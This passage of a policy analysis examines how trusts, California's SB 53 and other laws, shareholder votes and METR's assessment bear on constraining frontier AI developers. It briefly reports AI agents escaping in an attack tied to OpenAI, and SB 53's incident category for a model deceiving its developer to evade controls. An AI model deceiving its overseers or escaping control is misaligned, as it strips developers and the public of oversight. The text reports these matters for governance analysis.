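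Anthropic's trustees have less opportunity to overreach than Ben & Jerry's directors, who could announce a boycott themselves. The trustees can only choose directors, who then have to win a vote. A two-month delay is also easier to reverse than a public stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. But the delay could achieve little if a less careful rival released a similar model in the meantime, which is why Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at only one or two companies can do society much good.

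### What nobody has tested

The trustees and the founders have never publicly fought over a release. Gadinis told NPR that their agreement helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, but said the company felt it was "leading the pack" at the time. A delay that everyone wanted is little evidence of what the trustees would do if the founders objected, or if Anthropic were behind its competitors.

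The trust's directors have also accepted a major loosening of Anthropic's safety policy. When the company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the board approved the change unanimously. Hastings, who had been a director for nine months, may have found the company's reasons convincing, but none of the trust's directors used the vote to object.

Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose more now that it is listed, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will ask questions. That may make the next disagreement easier for outsiders to follow. There are few precedents for how those investors will react to a costly safety decision. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and sell nothing that might need to be withheld from the public.

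On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and will remain under human control. But according to thezvi, the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. If the trust's directors wanted to slow that work, they would be opposing the plan on which Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion.

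## What have laws and regulators made AI companies do?

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's charity can each restrain only one company. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, meant to restrain every frontier developer. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and required them to have yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

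Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. The legislature tried to follow them in SB 53, which he signed that September. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

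### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Both bills were about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The definition only covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

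SB 53 also kept the idea that developers should write safety plans, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but it dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits, which were cut from the final bill, would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

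Legislators removed the audits and made other concessions to satisfy the bill's opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

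The final law still gives the state some information it didn't have before. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't see these summaries, and companies may black out trade secrets in the documents they publish.

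The California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This may turn out to be one of the law's stronger parts, because a company can now be fined for exaggerating its precautions. But a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

### How the main laws compare

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to it in its final form. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, with a chapter on general-purpose models.

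| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
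| **Publish** | Safety framework, and a risk summary for each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data |
| **Report** | Critical incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| **Outside audit** | No, but must say whether outsiders took part in testing | No | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
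| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | No approval needed before release | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The two American laws mostly make companies describe what they already do, which explains why such laws could pass. The large developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before 2025, and Anthropic supported SB 53.

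Europe's rules go further by requiring the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, not just explain how it would. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects a problem, it can request documents, test the model and demand safeguards. If that isn't enough, it can require the company to take the model off the European market. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

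But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model. In the earlier example of a model that fails a biological weapons test a week before its release, the Commission would have to learn of the failure, investigate and decide within days. It would probably act only after the model had been available for weeks or months. The developer could also keep selling the model outside Europe.

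### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but the largest state action against an AI company, Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relies on older laws.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report that attack. Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident in 2025, so most categories now apply only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. The attack was serious but injured nobody. The one remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' escape meets that definition.

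SB 53's safety rules carry only fines, whereas Bonta's suit under older laws also seeks a court order. Advocates who want courts to change how a company works may therefore get more from the older laws than from SB 53.

SB 53's reporting rules are hard to evaluate because the state has yet to publish any results. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents, and the attorney general must produce one of whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymised, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

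In September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices nationally, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can obtain documents through such an inquiry, but the inquiry doesn't create new duties for the companies.

### Washington's attempts to overrule the states

No federal statute covers the risks that SB 53 addresses. For most of the past two years, federal politicians have argued more about whether to let states regulate AI companies than about what to require of the companies.

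In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then pursued a similar goal by executive order. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

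Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also reports that the FTC claimed, in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

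The administration has had some success without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on giving people notice, removed important safety and testing requirements.

A White House letter may have been enough to stop a Utah bill much like SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator and former Google sales manager, had proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Voters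 don't seem to have minded Fiefia's position, since he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote.

Congress returned to the subject the same month with a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the preemption, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

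In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on these developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the Utah bill. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, so a lawsuit like Bonta's would probably remain possible.

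The administration has responded to safety concerns with voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. California's legislators dropped a requirement for audits in 2025, so the accord could be useful if the companies keep their word. But it isn't legally enforceable. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, and Trump has opposed calls for the industry to slow down.

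### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

The new Congress doesn't meet until January, so the first effect has been on bills. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. The bill would then set a minimum for states without a law like SB 53, instead of limiting SB 53 as it did before. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

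Even with a Democratic House, a strong AI law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and the Democrats are well short of that. The House can block federal preemption of state AI laws much more easily than it can pass a strong law. It can also hold hearings and subpoena companies, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI.

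Some groups want more than disclosure. Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

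States may act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Even where the legislature passes nothing, the new attorneys general can bring the kind of general lawsuit that Bonta has brought in California.

The federal government adopted binding rules on chip exports in November. Frontier models need very large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States limits their export to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it restricted exports to seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply such chips to China. Congress was considering tighter controls in the annual defence bill. All these measures are meant to slow Chinese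 developers, and none sets rules for how American companies test their models.

### The case against regulation

Critics of regulation warn that it reduces the benefits of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects if businesses adopt AI faster.

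The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast points out. It also covers state AI laws of every kind. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, on many subjects besides catastrophic risk. SB 53 may make a few very large companies spend some staff time and money on legal work, but it doesn't restrict how a hospital or a factory uses AI. The figure is so broad that it is a poor argument against frontier safety laws in particular.

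CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a more persuasive complaint about inconsistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. States might also define AI products differently. A large company can afford lawyers to sort this out, but a small one might leave the state.

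Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections nationally, which would give companies one standard without weakening it. Differences between state laws are an even smaller problem for frontier models, because the revenue thresholds exempt small firms and New York largely copied California. But the objection will become stronger if more states write their own versions, and floor preemption would not prevent that because it sets only a national minimum. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than that minimum.

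Another worry is that if American developers slow down, Chinese ones will catch up and the world will get powerful AI from a less trustworthy source. Dario Amodei, who supports regulation, accepts part of this argument. NPR quotes him as writing that not building the technology may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

This is a serious objection to a long pause or a slow licensing system, but a much weaker one to existing laws, because publishing a safety plan hardly delays a model. The government can also protect an American lead by limiting what rivals can buy, though it has not done so consistently. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, though none had shipped by then. It is odd to reject a reporting rule because it might help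 China while approving sales of the chips that Chinese developers need most.

Industry pressure on California's SB 53 weakened the law and spared smaller developers. The risk in California has so far been a law too weak to constrain the largest companies, rather than the regulatory capture that free-market critics fear, in which the law protects those companies from competition.

Disclosure laws partly answer the objection that officials know too little about AI, because they let officials learn more before deciding what to forbid. It is doubtful that officials can learn enough this way, since even expert outsiders with excellent access have trouble.

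### Can the law keep up?

The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause. It examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR concluded that by October 2026 the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of the number and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

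METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Employees answered those polls quickly, and feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company as a whole moves 12 times as fast.

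The estimate could be too high. The index measures well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

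Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. That concern is fair, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to list its shares. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models.

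If METR is roughly right, the timing of legislation is a much bigger problem. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its weaker successor a year later, and the state's first summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. A three-year freeze on state laws would then span as much progress as about six years did at the earlier rate. Fiefia made the same point when he said "three years is a lifetime in AI" at the December debate.

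Faster progress also exposes a gap in what the laws cover. SB 53's public risk summaries are due when a company releases a model, but much of the acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate of the speed-up, in one of Anthropic's technical documents, was 1.7, and it rose to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. The state should learn about dangerous internal models from the confidential summaries, but companies choose what goes into them. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with internal data and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

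Safety frameworks have a related weakness. The blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If that policy counts as part of the framework SB 53 requires, Anthropic has to follow it. But Anthropic initially decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and an attorney general who disagreed would need technical evidence that even METR wasn't allowed to publish.

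Such evidence may also become harder to produce. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A law that depends on companies noticing when a model becomes dangerous will work less well if nobody can measure those abilities.

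Trahan's revised bill would address part of this problem. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors could then look at work inside the company before any product existed. Trahan has not released the full text, so it isn't yet clear who would choose the auditors, what they could publish or whether anyone could order a company to stop.

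## Can shareholders force a decision on an AI company?

Shareholders can act without waiting for Congress. Anyone can buy shares in most companies that develop frontier models, including Anthropic since November 2026. Shareholders have legal rights, and a fund with many shares can usually get a meeting with management. But founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, so their other shareholders can obtain information or damages more easily than they can stop a release.

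### What each tool can compel

Shareholders' most powerful tool is electing directors, because the board can stop a launch. But a director who loses an election may keep the seat. At Alphabet, a candidate who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and a board committee then reviews the offer, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

Investors can also punish directors by voting against them. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a report by the American shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, describes two public pension funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, that may oppose directors who supervise AI badly. Both funds would do so only after shareholders had suffered material harm. This gives boards little reason to worry about a disaster that harms only people who don't own shares.

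Shareholder proposals are easier to start. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, lets qualifying shareholders put a request in a company's voting materials. Most AI proposals ask for a report. One proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asks Alphabet to assess the risks of improperly using outside data to train and run its AI. The report should be prepared at "reasonable cost" and leave out trade secrets. If a majority voted for this and the board complied, the public would get a yearly document written by Alphabet.

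A shareholder could ask for more, such as a delay to a particular model. But the SEC's rule lets companies leave out proposals about their "ordinary business", and a company would probably argue that this includes release dates. The model might also be released long before the annual meeting, when shareholders vote.

Shareholders can demand to inspect some of a company's internal records, usually to investigate suspected wrongdoing before they sue. In the earlier example of a model that fails a biological weapons test, the board's minutes might show whether the directors knew about the result. Shareholders probably wouldn't see the minutes until months after the launch, too late to prevent it, but they could still use them to show who was responsible.

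Lawsuits over misleading disclosure are a stronger threat, because they can cost a company a lot of money. A listed company must tell investors about risks that could materially affect its business, in regular reports and in the prospectus it publishes when it sells shares. If it claims to test every model thoroughly but skips the tests, and its share price falls when the truth comes out, investors can sue for their losses.

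A company can avoid this kind of lawsuit, though, by warning investors that its next model might cause serious harm, and it can then release the model anyway. It also may not have to disclose a danger that would fall only on people other than its investors, because the duty to disclose protects investors' money.

Companies have no detailed rules on what to disclose about AI. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has made nonbinding recommendations that companies define AI, explain how the board oversees it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Wenger, in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, looked at the 2025 shareholder-meeting documents of the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Only 54% described any board oversight of AI, and 28% disclosed both board oversight and an AI policy. Meta named the committee responsible for AI but did not disclose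 which directors knew anything about AI or whether directors received training on it.

Shareholders can't use private talks to force a decision. The talks work when managers would rather make a small change than face a public argument, and most of the successes described below came about this way.

### Which companies could outsiders outvote?

The frontier developers differ in how much their shareholders can do:

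| Company | Who holds the votes | Could other shareholders outvote the insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Amazon | Many investors, with one vote per share | Yes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 53% | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | No |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk has supervoting shares | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, 50.1% plus the votes on their ordinary shares | No, unless the founders are divided |
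| OpenAI | Not listed; its charity appoints the directors | No public shareholders yet |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. SpaceX went public in June 2026. OpenAI announced the same month that it had filed confidentially to go public but that doing so might take a while, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

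Microsoft and Amazon are the only companies in the table where outside shareholders could clearly win a contested vote. Both matter to AI safety largely because they fund other developers and sell them computing power. Winning a vote at Amazon would not give its shareholders a vote on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares. Amazon could still put conditions on the computing power it supplies, but shareholders would have to persuade its board to do so.

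### Why unanimous outsiders still lose

A simple sum shows how much insiders' votes matter. If all the insiders vote against a proposal, then:

**total support = independent support × the share of votes that insiders do not hold**

Independent support here means the percentage in favour among everyone except the insiders.

Financial Express reports that the founders' Class F share at Anthropic carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. The founders could therefore use their share to defeat a safety proposal even if every Class A holder voted for it.

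The real gap would be much wider because the founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. For all seven, that comes to 11.2%, which leaves everyone else with about 38.7%. A proposal that won half of the outside votes would get about 19% of the total.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the arrangement would limit the influence of both institutions and ordinary buyers, and that the founders' interests might differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

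It takes four founders to decide how Anthropic's Class F share votes, and those four could pass a proposal even if every other shareholder opposed it. An advocate who wants to win a vote at Anthropic would therefore do better to persuade them than any number of pension funds.

Alphabet's votes are public, so the sum can use real numbers. In June 2026 its shareholders voted on the proposal for a report about AI data. Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders own almost entirely, carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes these totals from the results that Alphabet filed with the SEC:

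- Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the proposal, including abstentions.
- Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes. If insiders cast all of them, other shareholders cast about 4.01 billion, or 32.4% of the total.
- About 1.51 billion votes were in favour, which is 37.6% of those 4.01 billion.
- Multiplying 37.6% by 32.4% gives 12.2%, the official result.

More than a third of independent votes therefore amounted to less than an eighth of the total. No campaign could have changed the outcome, because all Class A shares together carry only 5.82 billion votes.

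The figure for independent shareholders is an estimate, because Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share. It would be lower if some Class B holders supported the proposal or didn't vote. Low turnout also weakened independent shareholders' position. They hold 41% of Alphabet's votes but cast only 32% of those counted on this proposal.

Even a majority of the independent vote is not enough to pass a proposal at these companies. According to Makinde and Lee's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 proposal for a yearly report on AI misinformation won 53.6% of the independent vote at Meta, but Zuckerberg defeated it with his shares.

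Independent shareholders also lack the votes to remove the unequal voting rights that limit their power. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote won an estimated 96% of independent votes but only 31% of the total. Glass Lewis reports that a similar proposal at Meta failed with 26.5% of the vote, although most independent shareholders supported it.

### What shareholders have voted on

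No shareholder proposal on AI in the reviews of recent votes has won an overall majority. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 AI proposals at American companies in 2026, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. Across all subjects, only 8% of the proposals voted on by the time the paper was written had passed, and nearly all of those were about corporate governance.

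Insiders' votes explain only part of this record. Majority Action looked at support from independent shareholders for the 18 AI proposals that came to a vote in 2025. Eight got more than 20%, and five of those got more than 30%. The other ten got 20% or less, so they would have failed even if founders had no special votes.

AI proposals also failed at Amazon, where no founder can block a proposal alone. The most popular AI proposal at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta in 2026 was a request for Amazon to report how AI and data centres would affect its targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and it won only 18.4% of the vote. Another proposal, for an AI advisory council focused on workers, got 0.001%.

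Glass Lewis found that average support at these three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, but the mix of proposals changed from year to year. Support was much steadier where shareholders voted on the same question in both 2025 and 2026. Support for the proposal on AI data stayed at about 12% at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta, from 9.9% to 10.2%. Support for the emissions proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Unpopular new proposals therefore probably account for much of the latest fall in the average.

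The subjects of shareholder proposals matter more to AI safety advocates than the percentages. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, which Hong wrote for the proxy adviser ISS, lists 13 subjects. Four are about climate, energy or water, two are about workers, and one covers privacy and the use of data. None is about catastrophic accidents or losing control of AI, and the closest is weapons development. Makinde and Lee, using a broad definition, found about 55 AI proposals in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. Human rights was the most common theme, with 14 proposals.

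None of these reviews describes a proposal about catastrophic risk, so the number appears to be zero. The votes at Alphabet in June 2026 show what shareholders considered instead:

| What the proposal asked for | Total support | Independent support (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| More disclosure on climate goals and data centres' power use | 7.3% | 22.6% |
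| Report on data privacy | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Two of the six proposals were about energy or water, and two were about data. Labour came up only in a separate proposal on immigration policy. Alphabet (2026) told its shareholders before the meeting that the board opposed every shareholder proposal on the ballot.

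The audit committee proposal came closest to what safety advocates usually want, because it would have made particular directors responsible for AI. But it focused on risks to the human rights of users and others, according to the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board about its own structure unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some investors may also have worried that audit committees were already overloaded.

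It is hard to predict from this how a proposal on catastrophic risk would do, and nobody seems to have asked shareholders about one. Those who see little point in a report on water might care more about a failed weapons test, or they might consider the danger too speculative or not their business.

The most successful AI proposal at Alphabet came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, while religious and labour-linked investors filed many of the others. Investors with different politics therefore distrust how AI companies behave, which could help anyone who files a safety proposal.

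### Changes won without a majority

A proposal can succeed without a vote if the company agrees to act in return for its withdrawal. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked several companies to publish reports on how they used AI, how their boards supervised it and what ethical rules they followed. Makinde and Lee report that it withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both. Similar proposals won 43.3% of the vote at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple that year, so Disney and Comcast had some reason to avoid a vote.

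Private talks have also changed companies' rules. Makinde and Lee work for SHARE, a Canadian nonprofit that negotiates with companies on behalf of investors. They write that SHARE's talks helped persuade two Canadian software companies, Open Text and Lightspeed, to make board committees formally responsible for AI risks. Open Text and another software company, Kinaxis, also strengthened their human rights policies to cover harm from AI. SHARE is describing its own achievements, but it claims only to have contributed to them.

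These talks achieved at Open Text almost exactly what SHARE failed to achieve at Alphabet with the audit committee proposal it filed for a church pension plan. A quiet request to a smaller company may work better because managers can agree without appearing to lose. Adding a sentence to a committee's charter also requires little of a software company.

In October 2025, Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met only once that year. It later cited the committee as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case in which a proposal on the 2026 ballot led the company to act. The evidence is thin, though, because Alphabet could have had other reasons to create the committee.

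Investors sometimes negotiate as a group. By 2025, 64 investors had joined a coalition on ethical AI convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies. The coalition reported that more companies had published ethical principles for AI, and that some credited it with speeding up their decision to do so.

These companies all agreed to publish something, amend a policy or assign responsibility to directors, but none agreed to delay a model or accept an outside limit on what it could build. Most weren't frontier developers, so they had no such decision to make. The agreements are evidence that shareholders can get small concessions. These may still be useful, because a committee with formal responsibility for AI has to answer for what it knew, and shareholders who later sue can cite its charter.

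### How shareholders' rights have narrowed

A company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it had legal grounds. In February 2025 the staff withdrew some earlier guidance that had favoured shareholders. In November 2025 they said they would stop giving their views on nearly all such requests for the 2026 season. According to Zepralka and colleagues, the staff cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already available.

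Companies did not exclude many more proposals in response, partly because they feared lawsuits. But shareholders submitted fewer proposals, about 789 compared with 951 the year before.

The change had a large effect at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none reached the ballot. A shareholder who thinks Amazon wrongly excluded a proposal can still sue, but that costs far more than answering a company's letter to the SEC.

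The SEC may go further. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has suggested that non-binding proposals, especially political ones, may be improper under state law, and his staff left companies free to ask for a ruling on that ground. If the argument succeeded, companies could exclude almost any AI proposal, since nearly all are non-binding. Zepralka and colleagues wrote that no company had tried it yet. They doubt that a new rule the SEC is working on could take effect before the 2027 meetings.

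The funds with the most votes also have a new reason to say less in private talks with companies. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company's voting shares must disclose its stake, but it can file a short form if it certifies that it isn't trying to influence who controls the company. In February 2025, SEC staff cast doubt on whether large investors that press management for changes could still use the short form. The other form is longer and more burdensome, so many big funds changed how they talk to companies. A small fund, such as a church pension plan, can still ask for what it likes.

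Proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote, are also under pressure. Funds use them because most funds own shares in hundreds or thousands of companies and can't study every proposal. In December 2025 President Trump accused the advisers of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and ordered the SEC to review its rules on them. A month later, an SEC official questioned whether investment managers who routinely follow an adviser's standard recommendations are meeting their duties to clients.

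Majority Action reports that JP Morgan and Wells Fargo are replacing proxy advisers with their own AI systems, and that Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season. AI could help small funds apply their own policies to every vote. But a system trained mainly on financial measures and past votes will probably oppose proposals about harm to the public, as most shareholders have.

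### The terms of recent listings

Companies can also limit shareholders' power from their first day on the market. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic offered the public only one of its five classes of shares. SpaceX gave Musk supervoting shares before its listing.

*SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public* (Renta, 2026), an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, describes several legal changes that make companies like SpaceX harder to challenge. In September 2025 the SEC decided to let companies go public with terms that send shareholders' claims to private arbitration instead of court. Arbitration is confidential, so other investors and the public would learn much less about what a company had done. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, prohibits these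 terms.

Delaware has weakened shareholders' rights in other ways, though. It has limited which internal documents they can inspect, and a 2025 law made it harder to challenge deals in which insiders have a conflict of interest. Since 2024 it has also let companies sign contracts that give a favoured shareholder the final say on decisions the board normally makes. Renta fears that founders and large investors will use these contracts to take control. In principle, a company could also use one to give a safety body such as Anthropic's trust the right to approve a release.

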